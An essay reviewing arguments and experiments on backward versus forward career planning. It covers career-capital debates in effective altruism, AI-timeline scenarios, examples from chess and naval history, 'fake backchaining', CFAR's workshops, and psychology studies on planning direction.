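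Ngo answered that a job at a top think tank would be ideal, but that few graduates can get one, so most face a harder choice between general and specialised experience. He added that the movement had tailored itself too closely to the jobs it then thought important. Politics, for instance, had only recently become a recommended path, and people who might have been well placed in it had gone elsewhere. Hutchinson's test works well if the list of priority paths is still right in ten years, which Ngo had some reason to doubt. The 2026 chapter is closer to Hutchinson's view, since it warns against taking a generically prestigious job to keep options open. But it recommends that people who remain extremely uncertain and can't explore further build transferable career capital.

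Another commenter went further than Ngo, arguing that graduates should join whatever was growing fastest. Aaron Gertler, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that fast growth can end in collapse, as it did at the blood-testing company Theranos.

Adekoya, Tan and Michael B. warn in *Should young EAs really focus on career capital* that people who leave to build career capital may change their values and never come back. They also question how much productivity depends on age. Between 1901 and 2008, physicists did their Nobel-winning work at an average age of 37, and pay may rise with age partly because of hierarchy. They report that in a 2020 survey, about twice as many community members prioritized career capital as prioritized immediate impact, so many members were already doing something like what Ngo recommended.

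Their last objection is that short AI timelines favour direct work now. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, addressed this question in a May 2026 podcast interview with Qureshi (2026) by describing three scenarios. In the first, AI automates AI research within a couple of years, and general-purpose AI follows by about 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay the automation of research to the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls, possibly for several decades. Exploring and building career capital become more worthwhile the longer general-purpose AI takes to arrive.

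Some people argue for acting as if the first scenario were certain, because the world would be least prepared for it. Todd thought that younger people should generally plan for something a little slower. A student may not graduate before 2029, and someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. But each person's help counts for less as more people start working on AI. Todd put the best year for a person's impact where the rising curve of their ability crosses this falling curve of leverage.

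Strictly, the point where the curves cross has no special meaning, because they measure different things. Waiting a year increases a person's impact if their ability grows enough to make up for the fall in leverage. If ability rises by 30% while leverage falls by 20%, impact rises by 4% (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). If ability rises by only 10%, impact falls by 12% (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88). This is why Todd's advice differs for established professionals, who have less career capital left to gain and can concentrate on the short scenario. Nobody can measure either rate well, and the calculation leaves out the chance that the help arrives too late.

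For people who want to move into AI work quickly, Todd described a route that can take a few months. They take a crash course, choose a broad kind of role, talk to people in the field, apply widely and, if they have time, produce a piece of work to show employers. Those who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere. The route still involves planning backward from a job, but over a much shorter period. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd suggested asking people at a target organisation what to do next to be in the best position for a job there in three months.

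## How working backward goes wrong, and what the evidence shows

Davis Kingsley's warning about backchaining concerned goals that are distant or involve many unknowns. A plan to get a particular job in three months, by contrast, has few steps, and someone at the hiring organisation can check them.

### Chains that are too long

Kingsley's main example is chess. It would be absurd to decide at the start of a game to win with a king and rook against a lone king, on one particular edge of the board, and to work back from there, because nobody can calculate a chain that long. Good players spend the opening and middle of the game building a general advantage, and plan for a particular ending only once they are well ahead. Kingsley recommended the same approach to distant aims in life, at least for people with a reasonable sense of where they are going.

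If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole plan works about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The true figure may be higher because real steps are often linked. For example, a person who wins a hard fellowship will probably also do well at the next interview. Adding a second route at each step, also with an independent 70% chance, raises each step's chance of success to 91% and the whole plan's to 62%. Savings, widely useful skills and a broad range of contacts are valuable because they open such second routes. A plan deserves suspicion if its early steps would be worthless unless every later one succeeded.

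One reader objected that chess is a toy example, and that even in chess, beginners gain a lot from studying the end of the game. They play better once they know what checkmate looks like. A player who knows that a king and two knights cannot force mate against a lone king will avoid trading down to that position.

Kingsley replied with the historical example of the Imperial Japanese Navy. Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 after destroying its fleet at Tsushima, and Japanese strategists expected one great battle to settle a war with the United States too. They planned backward from that battle to the kinds of ship they should build. Their submarines concentrated on wearing down the American fleet, so Japan neglected attacks on American merchant shipping and did too little to protect its own. The US Navy had started with similar ideas, but its losses at Pearl Harbor forced it to find another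 strategy, and it advanced from island to island without relying on any one battle. Kingsley acknowledged that America's industrial strength also mattered.

The reader thought the Japanese had considered too few scenarios. A forward planner can make the same mistake by thinking about air power but not sea power. The reader's counterexample was the Tet Offensive in Vietnam, which was a military defeat for the North and would have looked like a bad idea to anyone counting general advantage. The reader thought it still won the war by demoralising the American public. American planners might have seen the danger if they had listed the ways South Vietnam could still lose, much as people do in Murphyjitsu.

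The Japanese would probably have seen the threat to their shipping if they had listed more scenarios, but they still could not have decided when the American fleet fought. Any long chain that depends on a rival's choices has this weakness.

Another reader argued that distance matters less than the number of alternatives at each step (the branching factor). Chess has a huge number of possible checkmates, and many positions could come just before each one. The reader thought Japan's aim was to stop Western powers from breaking up its empire, and that there were only about four ways to do that: diplomacy, a deterrent threat, an army that could repel any attack, or control of the sea. A planner can examine four options one by one, even for a goal that is years away.

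The same reader applied this to Aaron Swartz's example of cutting the defence budget. Kingsley had warned that a smaller budget is probably a proxy for some deeper goal, and that an organisation built to achieve it would struggle to change course if another approach proved better. The reader suggested starting further back, by asking how to improve the world on a grand scale. Preventing wars is one of a handful of answers, and American invasions may be easier to prevent than religious civil wars, which leads to the defence budget. Someone who chose the budget cut this way would know what it was for and when to abandon it.

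The branching factor also explains why it can be efficient to plan from both ends, as 80,000 Hours recommends. With three options at each step, a six-step search in one direction reaches 729 end points (3⁶). Searching three steps forward from the present and three steps back from the goal reaches 27 on each side, or 54 in total. This reduces the work only if the planner can find where the two searches meet without comparing all 729 pairs (27 × 27). A computer can do this with an index, and a person can do it if the same job or qualification appears on both lists, which is more likely when the entries are specific.

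Planners can also avoid long chains by working at several timescales. One reader gave the example of a software founder who wants to sell the company. The next big step is to release a new version, which requires fixing a bug, which requires writing a few lines of code to record useful data. The founder plans today's step in this much detail but leaves next year's release as a single item.

A chain can be useful even if it is unlikely to come true. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* recommends writing a detailed story, even though it makes a poor forecast, because people can criticise it. In one of its examples, someone considers a job testing whether an AI company's models could help people make biological weapons. The tests do not make a model safer, so the work matters only if the results might lead the company to delay or restrict a model. Someone who doubts that they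 would knows which step to investigate, and may have a reason not to take the job.

### Fake backchaining

Checking a plan this way only helps people who are willing to change it. A researcher who posts on LessWrong calls plans "fake backchaining" when people present them as derived from a goal when they were not.

In the more obvious form, someone thinks of an action first, works forward to a good result and then writes the steps down in reverse. The researcher gives an example from their own work, a proposed literature review on stimulants. Someone else had suggested the project, and the researcher had reasoned forward only as far as making people who work on threats to humanity's survival more effective. The researcher thought the project was very valuable and could easily have written a backchain for it, but that would have implied more thought than they had given to questions such as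 how this cause compares with others.

The other form is harder to spot, because the planner does work backward but skips over the weak points. Suppose someone without a car wants ice cream. They need to have some at home, so they plan to drive to the shop. An honest planner remembers that they have no car and replaces the drive with a delivery, which requires money and therefore a job. A fake backchainer writes "I own a car" as the step before driving and continues working backward to the money and the job.

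The researcher tests for fake backchaining by pointing out a flaw in the plan. People who are honest but bad at backchaining are delighted to learn of an easier way to get what they want. Fake backchainers get angry, cannot pay attention, or listen politely and change nothing. The researcher admits that the last reaction is hard to tell apart from a sensible response to terrible advice. Asking the planner why they are keeping the step can help, since someone who has rejected bad advice should be able to explain what was wrong with it.

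For new, independent work, the researcher ranks genuine backchaining first, following curiosity or intuition without a plan second, and fake backchaining last. Curious people pick up a lot of information that may improve their plans later, and they enjoy themselves. Fake backchainers are miserable and resist new information, so they tend to stay stuck. The researcher believes most attempts to move people from curiosity to genuine backchaining push them into the fake kind instead.

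That last claim rests on one person's experience, but it is plausible wherever people have to produce a chain to get something. A grant applicant who must explain how a project will reduce a global risk has a strong reason to find a connection, even if it had nothing to do with why they chose the project. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* creates a similar risk for readers who follow it, although it acknowledges that sometimes the honest answer is that the work does not help. People will find that easier to admit if they can also say that they chose a project out of curiosity or because a friend suggested it.

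### Narrowness towards people

Even a sincere backchain can lead planners to undervalue people with no obvious place in it. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) lists "excessively narrow backchaining" among her complaints about CFAR's workshops from 2012 to 2020. She was frightened about AI risk all the time, and although she tried to take an interest in the guests, she was also there to make progress on that problem.

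This affected whom she paid attention to and invited back. She favoured guests who might do good AI safety work, especially those who were strong in mathematics or computing and thought in ways familiar to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. She also favoured likely donors and people who might organise alumni or spread the group's culture. She was too tired to take much notice of guests who were good at making things or had unfamiliar ways of doing research. Other leaders judged people similarly, and in her view this narrowed the alumni community.

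Someone who helped run workshops that recruited for MIRI described a related tension. Staff spent days in personal conversations with participants, trying to help them, and then met and fairly quickly ruled some of them out. This person thought the staff had handled the tension well, and pointed out that the recruiting was not a secret.

This narrowness is a poor strategy even for someone who cares only about AI risk, because a planner who values people for filling known gaps will overlook anyone who could show that the plan is wrong. But backchaining may not be the main cause, since fear and exhaustion can narrow people's attention even when they have no plan.

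CFAR no longer plans its workshops by working backward from a goal about AI, such as recruiting researchers or influencing policy. Salamon wants staff and guests to benefit in ways they can see for themselves in the short and medium term, rather than make sacrifices for a promised effect on the distant future. Guests should try a technique because it makes sense to them, and instructors should be as open to being changed by guests as guests are to being changed by them. All the instructors now work very part-time, partly so that their livelihoods don't depend on CFAR continuing.

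The new policy may cost CFAR donations. Most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk. In 2026 CFAR reported that it had missed its fundraising goal, though it continued to plan workshops. Salamon says she would rather close the organisation than return to the old approach.

She also thinks the old workshops did a lot of good. Many guests told her they had made friends there for the first time since leaving university ten or more years earlier. Some people went on to work at MIRI or helped found the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with AI risk. Others started businesses or changed habits that had been making them unhappy.

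Her evidence of improvement comes mainly from a workshop in November 2025. She felt relaxed around the participants, and a fellow instructor reported liking them for the first time "instead of feeling at war". The guests' favourite activity was a three-and-a-half-hour session in which they took turns working on whatever they liked while a partner helped. Similar earlier sessions had left many people feeling hurried or attacked. These signs are encouraging but come from one event and mostly from the people who ran it.

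Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and wrote its handbook, advised friends and family not to attend the new workshops. Sabien said that some staff had put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, and did not trust the same people to have fixed this. Salamon disagreed that staff had failed to care for participants in this way. She said she had generally told participants when she had an AI-related agenda that concerned them, and that her own criticism was about how CFAR had shaped its community. Sabien felt unable to give more detail, so outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. Most of the people Salamon heard from welcomed the workshops' return, including two former instructors who said so publicly.

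### Experiments on planning direction

In *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction*, Sharp and Eldar (2024) tested whether people work backward when it is efficient to do so, using six preregistered experiments with 1,299 participants. *Why people predict backward or forward*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of a maze where many paths lead from the entrance but only one reaches the exit, so it is quicker to trace the route back from the exit.

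Participants learned over many trials how likely each emoji was to lead to others. They then chose, without feedback, the actions most likely to produce emojis that earned large rewards. The researchers designed the choices so that people thinking forward and people thinking backward would answer differently. Participants mostly predicted backward when there were more possible end points than starting points, and forward when there were more starting points. The pattern held when they needed two actions to reach the reward.

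These results fit the argument about branching factors, but they do not show which direction suits a career. Because a graduate could end up in thousands of jobs, the argument favours working back from one specific role. It favours working forward if the goal is broad, such as preventing pandemics, since thousands of jobs could contribute to it. The participants could also learn the connections through repetition, which people cannot do with a whole career.

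The summary also mentions a bias in this kind of backward prediction, which depends on how common each starting point is. Suppose 1,000 people try to become policy advisers by studying law and 50 succeed, while 20 of the 100 who try through a science fellowship succeed. The fellowship has the higher success rate, 20% compared with 5%, but a planner who looks only at successful people would choose law, because 50 of the 70 advisers studied it. The reader who disagreed with Kingsley about chess suggested that a would-be president should look for what past presidents had in common, and 80,000 Hours tells people to study those who succeeded in a role. Anyone following either suggestion also needs to find out how many people took the same route and failed.

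Researchers told people which way to plan in other experiments. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) tested whether working backward would reduce people's usual tendency to expect to finish tasks earlier than they do. They randomly assigned people to list their steps from last to first, from first to last, or with no instruction about direction. The table shows how long before the deadline each group expected to finish, on average.

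| Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imaginary date | 232 students | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing an imaginary 12-page paper | 136 students | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Their own project, due within a month | 147 students | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Their own project, due within two weeks | 187 adults online | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

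Backward planners expected to finish later in every experiment, by about 0.39 standard deviations overall. Only the last experiment compared these predictions with when people actually finished. Among the 125 people who reported finishing their projects, backward planners finished an average of 0.18 days later than they had predicted, compared with 1.93 days for forward planners and 1.21 days for those given no instruction.

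Wiese and colleagues conclude that working backward made predictions more realistic without changing when people finished. But among people who finished, backward planners did so on average 2.6 days before the deadline, compared with 2.0 and 1.8 days in the other groups. Their earlier finishes account for about half of their advantage in accuracy, although the difference in finishing times could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out 36 people who replied but had not finished, and they may have been among the most over-optimistic.

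It is not clear why direction matters. Backward planners expected more obstacles in the first two experiments but not in the last two. Starting from the deadline may also pull people's estimates towards it, though the researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation. Their pooled results seem to contain an error, because the effects listed for the first and last experiments are almost identical on all six measures. The effects listed for the last experiment do not match its own averages for obstacles or number of steps, so the pooled effects on those measures are probably too large. The apparent error does not affect the result for expected finishing times.

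Working backward may also make people more motivated. Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) found in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* that backward planners were more motivated than forward planners, felt less time pressure, were more confident of reaching their goals and performed better. They attribute the extra motivation to a clearer view of the tasks required, especially when a goal is complex to plan. The five studies had about 300 university students in total, or roughly 60 each, according to KQED's *How reverse planning for goals can help students succeed in school*, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

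The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* suggests another reason, that people who start from the goal take success for granted, while forward planners have to think about what might go wrong. Wiese and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that working backward draws attention to obstacles. If backward planners do feel confident because they have skipped the obstacles, their motivation has drawbacks as well as benefits.

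The closest of these experiments to career planning are in a master's thesis, *Started from the future now we're here* (Boulton, 2019). Boulton asked undergraduates to describe the person they ideally wanted to become, in either the near or the distant future, and to plan how to get there by working forward or backward. Across three studies, Boulton found some evidence that working backward increased motivation for near-term visions, but none that it did so for long-term ones. Working backward did not make either kind of future feel closer. Because the results were inconsistent, Boulton advised companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises.

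Essays and two-week projects have a clear end, a deadline and steps the planner mostly knows, so they resemble a job application much more than a whole career. The experiments measured motivation, performance and the accuracy of time estimates, but not whether people had chosen a good goal or a good route to it. For someone committed to the wrong path, as Kingsley feared, extra motivation would make things worse.
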